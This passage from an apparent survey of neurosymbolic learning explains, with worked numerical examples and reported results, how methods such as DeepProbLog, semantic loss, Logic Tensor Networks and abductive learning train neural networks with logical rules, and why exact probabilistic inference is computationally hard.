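dL/dθ = dL/dP × Σᵢ (∂P/∂pᵢ)(∂pᵢ/∂θ),

where the pᵢ are the network's outputs. The circuit supplies the ∂P/∂pᵢ, and backpropagation supplies the ∂pᵢ/∂θ as it would for any classifier. In this example dL/dP is −1/0.62, so the loss has a slope of −1.13 for a₃ and −0.48 for a₅. Taken alone, these would push both probabilities up. But the softmax makes the digits compete, and "3" wins because its slope is steeper.

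The rule turns the label for the sum into a soft label for each digit. Given that the sum is 8, image 1 is a 3 with probability 0.56/0.62, or about 0.90. In ordinary supervised training, the slope for each score is the network's probability minus a target, which is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. Here the targets for image 1 are 0.90 for "3" and 0.10 for "5", so the slopes are 0.80 − 0.90 = −0.10 and 0.20 − 0.10 = 0.10. If we again treat the scores as the parameters, one step of size 1 raises the probability of "3" for image 1 from 0.80 to 0.83 and that of "5" for image 2 from 0.70 to 0.78. The probability that the sum is 8 rises from 0.62 to 0.68.

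The network learns nothing from some examples at first. If it were split evenly between 3 and 5 on both images in a pair labeled 8, the targets would also be even, and the weights would not change. Other pairs, such as two 3s labeled 6, break the tie.

The probabilities in the program can also be learned. In the alarm example, the probability that Mary calls has a slope of 0.45 with respect to the probability of an earthquake and 0.4 with respect to that of a burglary, so reports of her calls could train both probabilities.

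A practical drawback of the gradient semiring is that every part of the circuit has to carry a slope for every output. In *The Gradient of Algebraic Model Counting*, Maene and De Raedt (2025) instead run backpropagation from the top of the circuit down, which takes time proportional to the number of connections. On 100 formulas from a model-counting competition, their library Kompyle took 7.8 milliseconds on average to compute the gradient. The deep learning library PyTorch took about 7.7 seconds, and Jax, another such library, ran out of memory.

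### The first experiments

The single-digit addition test was the first in a series of experiments from 2018 and 2019 that became a model for much of the later work. A small network with about 44,000 parameters read the digits, using two convolutional layers to scan each image for local patterns.

For longer numbers, the program reads a list of images from left to right, multiplying its running total by ten and adding the next digit. Manhaeve and colleagues tested transfer to three-digit numbers in 2018, and the 2019 version repeated the test with two-digit numbers and gave exact figures. With this program, a network trained only on single-digit sums scored 93.4% on two-digit sums without further training, and one trained on 15,000 two-digit sums scored 95.2%, a difference within the noise. Misread digits would cause about this much error, since 97.2% accuracy on each of two columns gives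 94.5% on both. An ordinary network trained directly on two-digit sums scored 60.9% with 15,000 examples and 1.3% with 1,500, while the system with the rule scored 87.2% with 1,500.

Some of the 2019 experiments replaced a share of the sum labels with random numbers from 0 to 18. One version of the program included an extra fact with a learnable probability that a label was random. The table gives test accuracy on clean data.

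| Share of random labels | Ordinary network | Addition rule | Rule and noise fact | Share estimated by the program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 93.5% | 97.2% | 96.6% | 0% |
| 40% | 82.5% | 94.5% | 95.6% | 41.5% |
| 60% | 52.7% | 92.9% | 94.1% | 61.8% |
| 80% | 8.8% | 46.4% | 73.2% | 80.3% |

The noise fact makes little difference until most labels are wrong, and then it makes a large one. The program also estimated the share of bad labels to within two percentage points, although none were marked as bad. Including this kind of knowledge about the data took only a small addition to the program, while a standard classifier has no obvious place for it.

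Another group of tasks came from differentiable Forth, a 2017 system by Matko Bošnjak and colleagues. There a programmer writes most of an algorithm and leaves a hole for a network to fill. For sorting, the program is bubble sort, which repeatedly compares neighbouring numbers, and the hole is the decision whether to swap them:

```
hole(First, Second, First, Second) :- swap(First, Second, 0).
hole(First, Second, Second, First) :- swap(First, Second, 1).
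```

The neural predicate `swap` takes two numbers and returns 0 or 1. Each training example contains only an unsorted list and its sorted version. DeepProbLog and differentiable Forth both sorted perfectly after training on lists of two or three numbers. When the training lists had four numbers, differentiable Forth sorted 49% of test lists of length 8 and 21% of those of length 64, while DeepProbLog sorted all of them. DeepProbLog also scored 100% after training on lists of five and six numbers. Differentiable Forth runs its entire program as a chain of differentiable operations, which becomes very long when it sorts, whereas DeepProbLog does nearly all of the computation in logic.

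The comparison is a little uneven because the Forth accuracies came from Bošnjak's paper, not a new run. DeepProbLog's training time also grew from 11 seconds for lists of two to 245 seconds for lists of six, though the network only had to learn which of two numbers is larger. On a similar sketch for column-by-column addition, where the networks had to learn the resulting digit and the carry, both systems scored 100% at every length tested.

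Each word problem, such as how many books Robert has left, contains three numbers and comes with its final answer. Four small networks read the text and choose the order of the numbers, an operation to combine two of them, whether to swap the result with the third, and another operation. There are 6 × 4 × 2 × 4 = 192 possible calculations, and only the final answer shows which were right. DeepProbLog solved 96 to 97% of the problems and differentiable Forth solved 96%, so the probabilistic logic brought no clear gain here. Today's language models solve such problems without a program sketch.

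The last task in the 2018 paper was a game with a coin and two urns of coloured balls. A player wins if the two balls drawn have the same colour, or if the coin shows heads and at least one ball is red. The system received an image for the coin, the colours of the balls as numbers, and the result. The coin images were MNIST digits, with even numbers for heads, so the perception was easy. From 256 games, the system learned to recognise heads and tails and the balls' colours. It also learned the coin's bias and the mix of balls in each urn, which are probabilities in the program. It then predicted all 64 test games correctly.

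The 2019 version tested the same ability with a poker game. Each example showed four cards, two for each player, and gave the chances of the game's outcome. A fifth card, shared by both players, was hidden in 90% of the examples. In six of ten runs, the program learned how often each type of card appeared as the fifth card, to within half a percentage point. In the other four, the network confused some cards with one another, a kind of failure that a later section examines.

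### Rules with several solutions

In ProbLog, each combination of random choices leads to exactly one world. This suits addition but is awkward for puzzles, where a set of constraints can have several solutions or none. In answer set programming, a logic language for such problems, a programmer states what may be chosen and what is forbidden, and a solver finds the consistent solutions, called stable models.

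*NeurASP* (Yang, Ishay and Lee, 2023) connects networks to answer set programming, using the same idea as the neural predicate. It defines the probability of a stable model as the product of the network's probabilities for the choices in it, divided by the number of stable models that share those choices. If a network's reading of a Sudoku board left two valid solutions, each would get half of that reading's probability. Instead of a circuit, NeurASP uses the solver CLINGO to list every stable model that agrees with the label, then computes the gradient from their probabilities.

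On MNIST addition, NeurASP was about as accurate as DeepProbLog at each stage of training and took much less time. Yang and colleagues explained that the DeepProbLog version they tested was slower because it compiled a new circuit for every pair of images. Reusing circuits, as the 2019 version does, should remove much of the difference in time. Yang and colleagues also noted that circuits might work better on other problems, and called their NeurASP implementation a prototype that does not scale well because it lists all the models.

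Their Sudoku test shows that rules can also correct a network's reading after training. The network classifies each of the 81 cells in a picture of a board as empty or as a digit. The table gives the share of boards with no misread cells.

| Training boards | Network alone | With the rules against repeated digits | When the board must also have a solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 15% | 49% | 71% |
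| 19 | 72% | 90% | 95% |
| 23 | 93% | 99% | 100% |
| 25 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

With MNIST sums, keeping the probabilities at test time made little difference, because almost any pair of digits has a valid sum. In Sudoku, a misread cell usually breaks a rule, so the solver can reject it and use the network's next guess. Keeping the probabilities stops helping once the network reads perfectly, which took only 25 boards because a program had generated the images. The same trained network handled variants of Sudoku, such as one that bans repeats on the diagonals, after the programmers added a rule or two.

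More rules did not always help. In another experiment, a network learned to predict the shortest path through a small grid with eight missing connections. It found the right path in 22.4% of cases without rules and in 40.1% when the training rules required a connected path with as few steps as possible. Yang and colleagues then added a rule against using the missing connections. This rule was correct and part of the task's definition, but accuracy fell back to 22.7%. They attribute this to the missing connections differing from one example to the next, which makes the rule hard for the network to generalize.

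### Hypothetical questions and continuous quantities

A program that defines a probability for every world can also support counterfactual queries, which *DeepSWIP* adds to DeepProbLog. In the alarm example, we might know that Mary called and ask how likely it is that she would still have called without an earthquake. The worlds in which she called have a total probability of 0.14. Those in which there was also a burglary, so that the alarm would have sounded anyway, have a total of 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.05. The probability that she would still have called is therefore 0.05/0.14, or about 0.36.

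All these languages still need a finite list of possibilities for each network output. A temperature or a position in an image does not fit, unless we chop it into intervals. DeepSeaProbLog, which De Smet, Marra and colleagues (2023) presented in *Neural Probabilistic Logic Programming in Discrete-Continuous Domains*, lets a network output the parameters of a continuous distribution. One of their examples defines good weather as either snowy or mild and dry:

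```
humid(D) ~ bernoulli(humidity_net(D)).
temp(D) ~ normal(temperature_net(D)).

good_weather(D) :- temp(D) < 0, humid(D) =:= 1.
good_weather(D) :- temp(D) > 15, humid(D) =:= 0.
```

The sign `~` means "has the distribution", and the rules use the continuous quantity only in comparisons such as `temp(D) > 15`. Each comparison is true or false in a given world, so the rest of the logic is unchanged. Suppose the networks output a 0.4 probability of humid air and a temperature distribution with mean 18 and standard deviation 3. The temperature exceeds 15 with probability 0.84, and snow is practically impossible, so the probability of good weather is 0.6 × 0.84, or about 0.50.

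Such probabilities are generally integrals with no simple formula. DeepSeaProbLog compiles the logic into a circuit, handles the discrete parts exactly, and estimates the rest by averaging over random samples. Training needs slopes with respect to the network's outputs, but a randomly drawn temperature has no obvious one. The system therefore draws a standard random number *u* and sets the temperature to mean + *u* × standard deviation, which varies smoothly with the mean and standard deviation. The comparison with 15 also hinders training because it jumps from false to true and, like the argmax, has zero slope everywhere else. During training, DeepSeaProbLog replaces it with a smooth S-shaped curve. De Smet and colleagues proved that the resulting error vanishes as the curve becomes infinitely steep, but they admit that finding a good schedule for steepening it is not trivial.

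DeepSeaProbLog was tested on images with a handwritten year somewhere in them. The labels gave the four digits but not their positions. For each digit, a network predicted a distribution over positions, and the program required the positions to be in the right order. Neither the years nor the individual handwritten digits in the test had appeared in training. DeepSeaProbLog read 93.8% of the years correctly. Logic tensor networks, which use degrees of truth instead of probabilities, reached 76.5% with the same ordering rule, but they could apply it only to average positions, and their results varied widely between runs. A network without the rule reached 54.7%. DeepSeaProbLog was much less accurate at locating the digits. The regions it predicted overlapped the true ones by only 17.7% on average, although this was still the best score of the three.

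## What other ways are there to train a network with logical rules?

DeepProbLog uses its rules to compute every answer, during training and afterwards, which requires summing the probabilities of the possible worlds in which that answer holds. Other methods rely less on rules. Some add a rule to the loss as an extra term, or use the rules to infer from the label which concepts the network should have predicted. Others change the logic by replacing true and false with degrees of truth or by allowing similar symbols to match.

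### Penalizing outputs that break a rule

Suppose a photograph shows a single animal, and a network outputs 0.7 for "cat", 0.2 for "dog" and 0.1 for "horse". Exactly one of the three should be true. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge*, treat the outputs as independent coin tosses and compute how likely the tosses are to satisfy the rule. The semantic loss is the negative logarithm of that probability. For a rule α and outputs p, it is

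L(α, p) = −log Σ ∏ pᵢ ∏ (1 − pᵢ).

The sum runs over all assignments that satisfy α. The first product covers the outputs that are true in an assignment and the second those that are false. Three assignments satisfy "exactly one":

| True output | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| cat only | 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.9 | 0.504 |
| dog only | 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.9 | 0.054 |
| horse only | 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.1 | 0.024 |

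The outputs with exactly one animal have a total probability of 0.582, so the loss is −ln 0.582, or about 0.54. The other 0.418 belongs to outputs such as "cat and dog" or no animal. The slopes of the loss with respect to the three probabilities are −0.79 for "cat", 0.67 for "dog" and 0.65 for "horse", so gradient descent raises the probability of "cat" and lowers the other two.

This calculation needs no label, so the loss is useful for unlabeled images. Xu and colleagues added it to ordinary classifiers that had labels for only a few of their training images. The table compares the classifiers' test accuracy with that of ladder networks, a leading method at the time for partly labeled data.

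| Images | Labels used | Ordinary network | With semantic loss | Ladder network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 100 | 78.5% | 98.4% | 98.9% |
| Fashion items | 100 | 69.5% | 86.7% | 81.5% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 4,000 | 77.1% | 81.8% | 79.6% |

The CIFAR-10 figure comes from a single run, and the extra term made almost no difference with all the labels. The "exactly one" rule also encodes very little knowledge. Much of the gain seems to come from pushing the network toward confident predictions, since a standard penalty on unconfident ones reached 96.3% on MNIST with 100 labels.

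The semantic loss helped more when the rules were more complex. In one test, a network received a 4 by 4 grid with some connections missing and had to mark the connections on the shortest path between two points. Without the semantic loss, it got 85.9% of the individual connections right, but only 7.0% of its outputs formed a valid path and 5.6% were fully correct. With the loss, 69.9% were valid paths and 28.5% were fully correct, although accuracy on individual connections fell to 83.1%. In another test, the network saw how a person ranked six kinds of sushi and had to predict their ranking of four more. The loss raised the share of valid rankings from 2.7% to 55.3% and of correct ones from 1.0% to 13.6%. These are large improvements, but about 30% of the outputs in the path test still broke the rule the network was trained on.

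Xu and colleagues proved that, up to a constant factor, their formula is the only one that satisfies a short list of reasonable requirements. For example, making a rule stricter must never lower the loss. Two logically equivalent rules therefore always have the same loss, even if they are written differently.

For MNIST addition, the network can output the digits and the sum separately, and the semantic loss trains them to agree. The digits in the two images from the last section add up to 8 with probability 0.62, so if the label is 8, the semantic loss is −ln 0.62, or 0.48, the same as DeepProbLog's loss. After training, however, the network predicts the sum directly, without using the rules, as Marconato and colleagues explain. This saves memory because the circuit is no longer needed, but the predicted sum isn't guaranteed to match the predicted digits.

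### Degrees of truth

Fuzzy logic gives each statement a degree of truth between 0 and 1 and replaces each connective with arithmetic. "Not a" is usually 1 − a. "And" and "or" have several versions, and the table shows three. The last two columns apply each "or" to a statement with degree 0.5. The bottom row gives the correct values for a statement with probability 0.5.

| Operators | a and b | a or b | "a or a" | "a or not a" |
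|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product | ab | a + b − ab | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Łukasiewicz | max(a + b − 1, 0) | min(a + b, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| Gödel | min(a, b) | max(a, b) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Probability | | | 0.5 | 1 |

In logic, "a or a" is equivalent to a, and "a or not a" is always true, but no set of fuzzy operators preserves both properties. The product operators preserve neither because they treat the two occurrences of a as independent.

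These errors affect training. The rule "there is a pedestrian or there is no pedestrian" holds for every image, so training on it should not change the network. But under the product operators its degree of truth is 1 − a + a², which has slope 2a − 1. If the network outputs 0.6 for a pedestrian, training on this rule pushes the output up, and if it outputs 0.4, training pushes it down. Repeating a statement also changes the strength of the push. The slope of "a or a" is 2 − 2a, while that of a alone is 1, so writing a twice makes the push 1.8 times as strong when a is 0.1 and a fifth as strong when a is 0.9.

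Xu and colleagues ran into this problem when they tried to express "exactly one" in fuzzy logic as an alternative to their own loss. One way of writing the rule had a truth value of 1 whatever the network's output, and another stayed within 0.01 of 1, so neither could train the network. With the Łukasiewicz operators, for example, if the softmax outputs are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, "at least one is true" has a truth value of min(0.7 + 0.2 + 0.1, 1) = 1, and "cat and dog are not both true" has a truth value of min(0.3 + 0.8, 1) = 1. The same holds for any three outputs that sum to 1.

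In Łukasiewicz logic, contradictory rules can all have the maximum value of 1. For example, no assignment of true and false satisfies all four of the rules "a or b", "a or not b", "not a or b" and "not a or not b", but each has value 1 when a = b = 0.5.

Some operators also give poor gradients. *Analyzing Differentiable Fuzzy Logic Operators* (van Krieken, Acar and van Harmelen, 2020) compares many operators and finds many of the best known unsuitable for training. The Łukasiewicz "and" is zero, and gives no gradient, whenever its two inputs sum to less than 1. If a rule must hold for n objects, only a fraction 1/n! of the possible inputs gives any gradient, which for ten objects is about one in 3.6 million. The Gödel "and" passes the gradient only to its smallest input, so for the rule that all ravens are black, the whole gradient may go to one raven that someone has painted red. The product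 operators behave better, but multiplying many small numbers soon exceeds a computer's precision, so implementations often add logarithms instead.

Rules of the form "if a then c" pose a further problem, because training can make them truer by either raising c or lowering a. The product version gives such a rule a degree of truth of 1 − a + ac. If a network outputs 0.6 for "raven" and 0.1 for "black", the rule "ravens are black" has degree 0.46, with a slope of −0.9 for "raven" and 0.6 for "black", so training mainly lowers "raven". *Optimisation in Neurosymbolic Learning Systems* (van Krieken, 2024) illustrates this with a network that is shown a white raven and gets the feedback that the bird is not a raven. The 2020 study proposed new implication operators to correct the imbalance. In its experiments, the combinations of operators that improved most on ordinary training no longer obeyed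 the usual laws of logic.

The corrections can still be sensible. One of the study's examples uses the rule that parts of a chair are cushions or armrests. The network assigns a probability of 0.9 to one object being a chair and 0.95 to a second object being part of it, but only 0.5 to the second being a cushion and 0.1 to it being an armrest. With the product operators, the largest slope by far, 0.77, is for "cushion", so training mostly strengthens the more plausible label.

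### Logic Tensor Networks

The best-known system built on fuzzy logic is Logic Tensor Networks, which Luciano Serafini and Artur d'Avila Garcez introduced in 2016. Badreddine, d'Avila Garcez and colleagues (2020), in *Logic Tensor Networks*, describe the full language. Each predicate is a network or other differentiable function that outputs a degree of truth, and connectives use the product operators. "For all" and "there exists" are adjustable averages:

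for all: 1 − ((1/n) Σ (1 − aᵢ)ᵖ)^(1/p)

there exists: ((1/n) Σ aᵢᵖ)^(1/p)

The exponent p sets how strict the quantifiers are. If a rule holds to degrees 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2 for three objects, the truth value of "for all" is 0.63 with p = 1 and 0.52 with p = 2, and it approaches the minimum, 0.2, as p grows. Training adjusts the networks to maximize the combined truth of all the rules.

For MNIST addition, the rule is that for every training pair there exist two digits, shown in the two images, that add up to the label. In the running example, nine digit pairs add up to 8. Two of them have degrees 0.56 and 0.06, and the rest have 0. With p = 1, "there exists" gives 0.62/9, or 0.07. This is the DeepProbLog probability divided by nine, so within one example the slopes have the same proportions as in DeepProbLog. With p = 6, it gives 0.39.

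Badreddine and colleagues found that p = 1 was good enough for learning, although a truth value of 0.07 doesn't indicate whether the sum is right. Starting with p = 2 worked badly, because a higher exponent favors whichever digits score well in the untrained network. Raising p gradually from 1 to 6 looked most promising, but about one run in five still got stuck at the start. This is the method's main weakness, and the published accuracies hide it by averaging only the best 10 of 15 runs, as they also do for the ordinary network. By this measure, Logic Tensor Networks were about as accurate as DeepProbLog. Training took roughly as long as for an ordinary network.

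Researchers continue to develop the approach. *logLTN* (2023) does the whole calculation in logarithms to keep it numerically stable for any formula. *sLTN* (Rinaldi and Serafini, 2026) adds explicit time steps, sequence positions and graph nodes to the language. In its running example, a handwritten digit appears gradually in a video, and one rule states that a digit complete in one frame must also be complete in the next. The paper also lists applications of the original system in image interpretation, recommendation and medical decision support, as well as more recent work combining it with large language models.

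### Working backwards from the answer

Abductive learning leaves the logic exact and changes what the network trains on. Abduction means reasoning from an observation to something that would explain it. Here the observation is the label, and the explanation is a set of concept values. *Curriculum Abductive Learning* (2025) describes two steps. A reasoner first lists all the concept values that give the right label under the rules, then selects the set closest to the network's own prediction. In symbols, if c̄ is the network's top guess, y the label, K the rules and d a measure of distance, the selected values are

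ĉ = argmin d(c̄, c) over all c that give y under K.

The network then trains on ĉ as if a person had supplied these concept labels, and the cycle repeats.

In the earlier example, a network sees images of a 3 and a 5, labeled with their sum, 8. It reads them as an 8 and a 5 because it gives the first image 0.525 for "8" and 0.475 for "3". With a hard hand-over, the program returned 13 and the network learned nothing. Abduction starts from the label 8. If the distance is the number of changed digits, two explanations need only one change, 3 + 5 and 8 + 0. The network's probabilities can break the tie. If it gives the second image 0.99 for "5" and 0.001 for "0", the first explanation has probability 0.47 and the second 0.0005. The reasoner therefore gives the network 3 and 5 as new targets, both correct, without supplying a gradient.

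Abductive learning trains the network on one explanation, whereas DeepProbLog spreads its targets over all of them. In the last section, DeepProbLog's targets for an image were 0.90 for "3" and 0.10 for "5", and abduction would make them 1 and 0. Using one explanation does harm when it is wrong. Suppose the untrained network reads the 3 and the 5 as two 4s. These add up to the correct sum, 8, so abduction leaves them unchanged and the network trains on two wrong digits. Other pairs, such as two 3s labeled 6, may later correct the mistake, but *Explanation Selection in Abductive Learning* (2026) warns that training can entrench a wrong explanation that later changes to the optimization may not undo.

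The list of explanations can also get long. A sum of two single digits has at most ten explanations, but a sum of 9,999 from two four-digit numbers (with leading zeros allowed) has 10,000. *A rule-general abductive learning by rough sets* (2023) notes that the search for consistent concept values has a non-convex objective, which can have several separate optima. Abductive learning therefore uses derivative-free optimization, which compares candidates without computing gradients.

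### Matching symbols by similarity

In all the methods so far, a symbol either matches another or it doesn't. Suppose a program contains these lines:

```
grandfather(X, Y) :- father(X, Z), parent(Z, Y).
dad(tom, ann).
parent(ann, leo).
```

A Prolog system cannot prove `grandfather(tom, leo)`, because `dad` and `father` are different symbols. The step that compares them is unification. Neural theorem provers, which Tim Rocktäschel and Sebastian Riedel introduced in 2017, make this step soft. Each symbol has a vector of numbers, and two symbols match to a degree that falls with the distance between their vectors, for instance

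match = exp(−distance).

If the vectors for `dad` and `father` are 0.1 apart, they match to degree 0.90. A proof's score is that of its weakest match, so this one scores 0.90. With `teacher` in place of `dad`, at a distance of 2, it would score 0.14. Training moves the vectors so that true conclusions score higher, which lets the system learn that two words mean the same thing. But every symbol matches every other to some degree, so the prover has many more partial proofs to consider, and a conclusion may rest on a similarity that is wrong.

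SoftReason, which AbdAlmageed proposed in 2026, applies a similar idea to images. For each image it takes 20 candidate entities, such as people and places, and 100 relations from Wikidata, a public database of facts. A network scores every combination of two entities and a relation, for example that a certain person was born in a certain city, which makes 40,000 scores in all. SoftReason then derives new facts by chaining pairs of existing ones through an intermediate entity. The programmer doesn't supply the rules for this chaining. The system learns eight of its own, each a weighted mixture of relations. It runs three rounds, and after each it updates every fact's score F with the score T of the latest derivation:

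F′ = 1 − (1 − F)(1 − T).

This is the product "or", so it has the same problem with "a or a". If the same derivation contributes 0.5 in every round, the fact's score rises from 0.5 to 0.75 to 0.875 without any new evidence. The training objective discourages this by penalizing further change after the last round. Chaining also averages over the 20 possible intermediate entities. If one of them links two facts with a score of 0.9 and the other 19 contribute nothing, the derived fact scores only about 0.11. These scores may rank answers well, but they are not probabilities.

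AbdAlmageed tested SoftReason on questions about photographs of well-known people. Answering them requires facts from Wikidata. SoftReason answered 94.3% correctly, and the best earlier system in the comparison answered 62.4%. SoftReason only has to choose among its 20 candidates, which may make its task easier than that of the earlier systems. It scored higher on questions that need two facts (98.2%) than on those that need one (93.2%). The paper reports no results for a version without the chaining steps, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from deduction. The system uses Wikidata only during training, and at test time it answers from the image and its learned weights.

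AbdAlmageed presents SoftReason as a way to close the gradient gap, which the paper calls the fundamental limitation of existing neuro-symbolic pipelines. Systems that pass on only the network's top guess, such as NS-VQA, do have this gap. DeepProbLog and the semantic loss don't, although the paper cites them in support. Both train the network using slopes like the one in the last section, where the probability of the sum had a slope of 0.7 with respect to the network's output for "3". Badreddine and colleagues also describe gradients as passing through the logic in DeepProbLog and in Logic Tensor Networks. The difference is that SoftReason learns its rules, whereas a person normally writes them for those methods.

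### Layers that guarantee the rules

A loss can only encourage a network to follow a rule. A guarantee requires applying the rule to the final output. One way is to set the probability of every forbidden assignment to zero and rescale the other probabilities so that they add up to 1. In the animal example, the three permitted outputs had probabilities 0.504, 0.054 and 0.024. Dividing by their total, 0.582, gives 0.87 for "cat", 0.09 for "dog" and 0.04 for "horse". An output with two animals now has probability zero, however badly the network has been trained. Marconato and colleagues write the general formula for probabilistic systems this way, with a constant for the rescaling.

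A layer can also enforce a rule by adjusting scores. If every pedestrian is a person, the layer can raise the score for "person" to match the score for "pedestrian" whenever it is lower. If "person" scores 0.6 and "pedestrian" scores 0.8, the layer raises "person" to 0.8. Whatever cutoff the car uses for both scores, it can no longer report a pedestrian who is not a person. Marconato and colleagues describe CCN+, a 2024 system by Eleonora Giunchiglia and colleagues, as a fuzzy-logic layer whose outputs always comply with the rules.

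These guarantees cover only how the outputs relate to each other, so the outputs can still be wrong. If the network misclassifies a lamp post as a pedestrian, the layer will also classify it as a person. A network trained with any of these methods can also learn the wrong meanings for its concepts and still satisfy every rule.

### Comparison with probabilistic logic

When the concept extractor is completely certain, probabilistic logic, Logic Tensor Networks and abductive learning all give the same label as ordinary logic, and so does a network whose semantic loss is zero. The methods differ when the extractor is uncertain, as it is for much of training.

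| Method | Faithful to the rules? | Main cost | Local minima | Rules guaranteed at test time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilistic logic | yes | sum over possible worlds | less prone | yes |
| Semantic loss | yes | the same sum, in training only | less prone | no |
| Logic Tensor Networks | depends on the wording and operators | one evaluation of each formula | more prone | no |
| Abductive learning | yes | search for explanations | more prone | yes |
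| Soft unification | no, near matches count | many partial proofs | little evidence | no |

The entries on local minima for the first four methods follow Marconato and colleagues, who consider Logic Tensor Networks and abductive learning more likely to get stuck. Probabilistic logic can also get stuck. In DeepProbLog's poker experiment, four runs in ten confused some of the cards. Logic Tensor Networks use the rules at test time by choosing the label that best satisfies them given the most likely concepts, but if those concepts already contradict the rules, the output will too.

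The methods that usually need less computation can still need a lot of it. In Logic Tensor Networks, the rule for adding two-digit numbers ranges over four digits, which allow 10,000 combinations, before a filter keeps those that match the label. Abductive learning may have to search just as many candidates. Exact probabilistic methods also have to account for all of them, but a good circuit can group them instead of visiting each one separately.

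## Why is the reasoning step so expensive, and how far has the cost been cut?

The amount of computation that exact probabilistic inference needs depends on how well a circuit can group the combinations of concepts consistent with a label. Since DeepProbLog, researchers have looked for better groupings, ways to skip most combinations, and faster hardware.

### Counting with weights

Maene, Derkinderen and De Raedt (2024), in *On the Hardness of Probabilistic Neurosymbolic Learning*, study the calculation that most of these systems share, weighted model counting. The weighted model count of a formula φ, written WMC(φ), is the total probability of the assignments that make φ true, the same sum that appears inside the semantic loss. The weight w of a variable is its probability of being true. Suppose φ is "(a or b) and (not b or c)", with weights 0.5 for a, 0.1 for b and 0.25 for c. Four of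 the eight assignments satisfy it:

| a | b | c | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | false | false | 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.75 | 0.3375 |
| true | false | true | 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.25 | 0.1125 |
| true | true | true | 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.25 | 0.0125 |
| false | true | true | 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.25 | 0.0125 |

The total is 0.475. Splitting on b gives the same total in fewer steps. If b is true, the formula reduces to c, which has probability 0.25. If b is false, it reduces to a, which has probability 0.5. The total is therefore 0.1 × 0.25 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.475. Compiled circuits are fast because they use splits like this one, but some formulas have few useful splits.

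Complexity theory explains why no method works well on every formula. Deciding whether a formula has a satisfying assignment is NP-complete. A proposed solution is easy to check, but no known method finds one quickly in all cases. Counting the solutions is at least as hard, because the count also shows whether a solution exists. If every weight is 0.5, the weighted model count of a formula with n variables is its number of solutions divided by 2ⁿ, so a program that computes weighted counts can also count solutions. Weighted model counting is among the hardest problems in #P, the class of problems that involve counting easily checked solutions.

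Estimating the value with a guaranteed error bound is also hard. A method that is always within 10% of the true value, for example, must return zero when the formula has no solution and a positive number when it has one, so it would still decide satisfiability.

Training needs only the gradient of the count, but Maene and colleagues show that computing it exactly is as hard as computing the count itself. The slope of the count with respect to one variable's weight is the count with that variable set to true minus the count with it set to false. For b in the example, that is 0.25 − 0.5 = −0.25. Conversely, if we add a new variable t and form "φ and t", the slope with respect to t's weight is the count of φ. Even approximating the gradient within a guaranteed relative error is NP-hard.

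The guarantee has to bound the relative error. Early in training, the correct label often has a probability near zero, so an estimator that always returns a zero gradient has a tiny squared error, even though the network learns nothing from it.

These are worst-case results, so they do not rule out fast methods for particular rules, and addition turns out to be such a case.

### Sixty-four ways to make 135

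Two digits can add up to 13 in six ways, from 4 + 9 to 9 + 4. Two two-digit numbers can add up to 135 in 64 ways, from 36 + 99 to 99 + 36. Van Krieken and colleagues use these figures to show how fast the problem grows. Each extra digit multiplies the number of possible pairs by about ten, so for 15-digit numbers, a method that lists every pair would have to list around 10¹⁵ for each training example.

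Adding any one pair of numbers remains trivial, but the reasoning step is slow because there are so many pairs. When van Krieken and colleagues timed DeepProbLog on single inputs, each extra digit made it about 100 times slower. At that rate, a computer 100 times as fast could handle only one more digit per number in the same time.

### Sampling works late in training

One shortcut is to sample readings, as REINFORCE does. The number of samples needed for a reliable estimate is inversely proportional to the label's probability, so with long numbers and an untrained network, most batches of samples contain no useful information.

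This changes as the network becomes confident. Maene and colleagues trained a network on four-digit sums with exact gradients and compared them at every step with REINFORCE's sampled estimates. The estimates were useless for about the first 700 steps. They then quickly became close to the exact gradients, because the network now assigned most of the probability to a single reading of the images and most samples matched that reading.

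However, the network was trained with exact gradients for those 700 steps, and it might never have reached that point with sampling alone. Maene and colleagues also prove that, in the worst case, sampling comes with a guarantee only if the network is already right about nearly every concept. The share it may still get wrong shrinks as the number of concepts grows, so labelling some of them by hand does not remove the problem.

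Their own estimator, WeightME, samples only from assignments that satisfy the formula, each in proportion to its probability. It then compares how often a variable is true in these samples with the weight that the network gave it:

slope of log WMC for x = average of (1/w(x) if x is true, −1/(1 − w(x)) if x is false).

In the example, b has weight 0.1 but is true in only 5.3% of the satisfying cases (0.025/0.475). The average is 0.053/0.1 − 0.947/0.9 = −0.53, which matches the exact slope, −0.25/0.475. Because the slope is negative, training would lower b's weight.

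The number of samples WeightME needs does not grow with the size of the formula, as long as the two frequencies differ by some minimum amount. Drawing samples in exactly the right proportions is as hard as counting, so WeightME uses approximate samplers that call a satisfiability solver. These solvers handle many large formulas quickly in practice, though this is not guaranteed, and the number of calls grows only logarithmically with the number of variables.

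### Compile once, then reuse

Knowledge compilation does the hard computation first. Once DeepProbLog has compiled a formula into a circuit, each evaluation takes time proportional to the circuit's size. But compilation can take exponential time and memory, and the circuit can be exponentially large.

When a circuit does fit in memory, reusing it saves a lot of time. XLOG, a company-built engine that keeps circuits and gradients on the graphics processor (GPU), stores each circuit under a key that depends on the formula's structure. In a single-digit addition test with 512 images, the first pass over the data took 71.7 seconds and later passes took 0.25 seconds each. Over three passes, storing the circuit cut training time from 243 to 89 seconds.

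XLOG also proves that each circuit is equivalent to the formula it came from. A solver searches for an assignment that makes the formula true and the circuit false, then for one that does the opposite. If neither exists, the two are equivalent. This check took about 99% of the compilation time in one test. It catches faulty circuits, which would corrupt every probability and gradient computed from them, but it does not cover the earlier step from program to formula.

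Keeping the data on one processor helps less. In a typical training step for addition, a forced round trip to the main processor took 9.6 of 59.3 milliseconds. On five small programs, XLOG was 45 to 100 times slower than ProbLog2, a mature engine that runs on an ordinary processor, because XLOG spends a fixed amount of time launching, compiling and checking on every call. *XLOG* reports addition results only for single digits, with 95.6% accuracy for XLOG and 94.7% for Scallop, a rival system.

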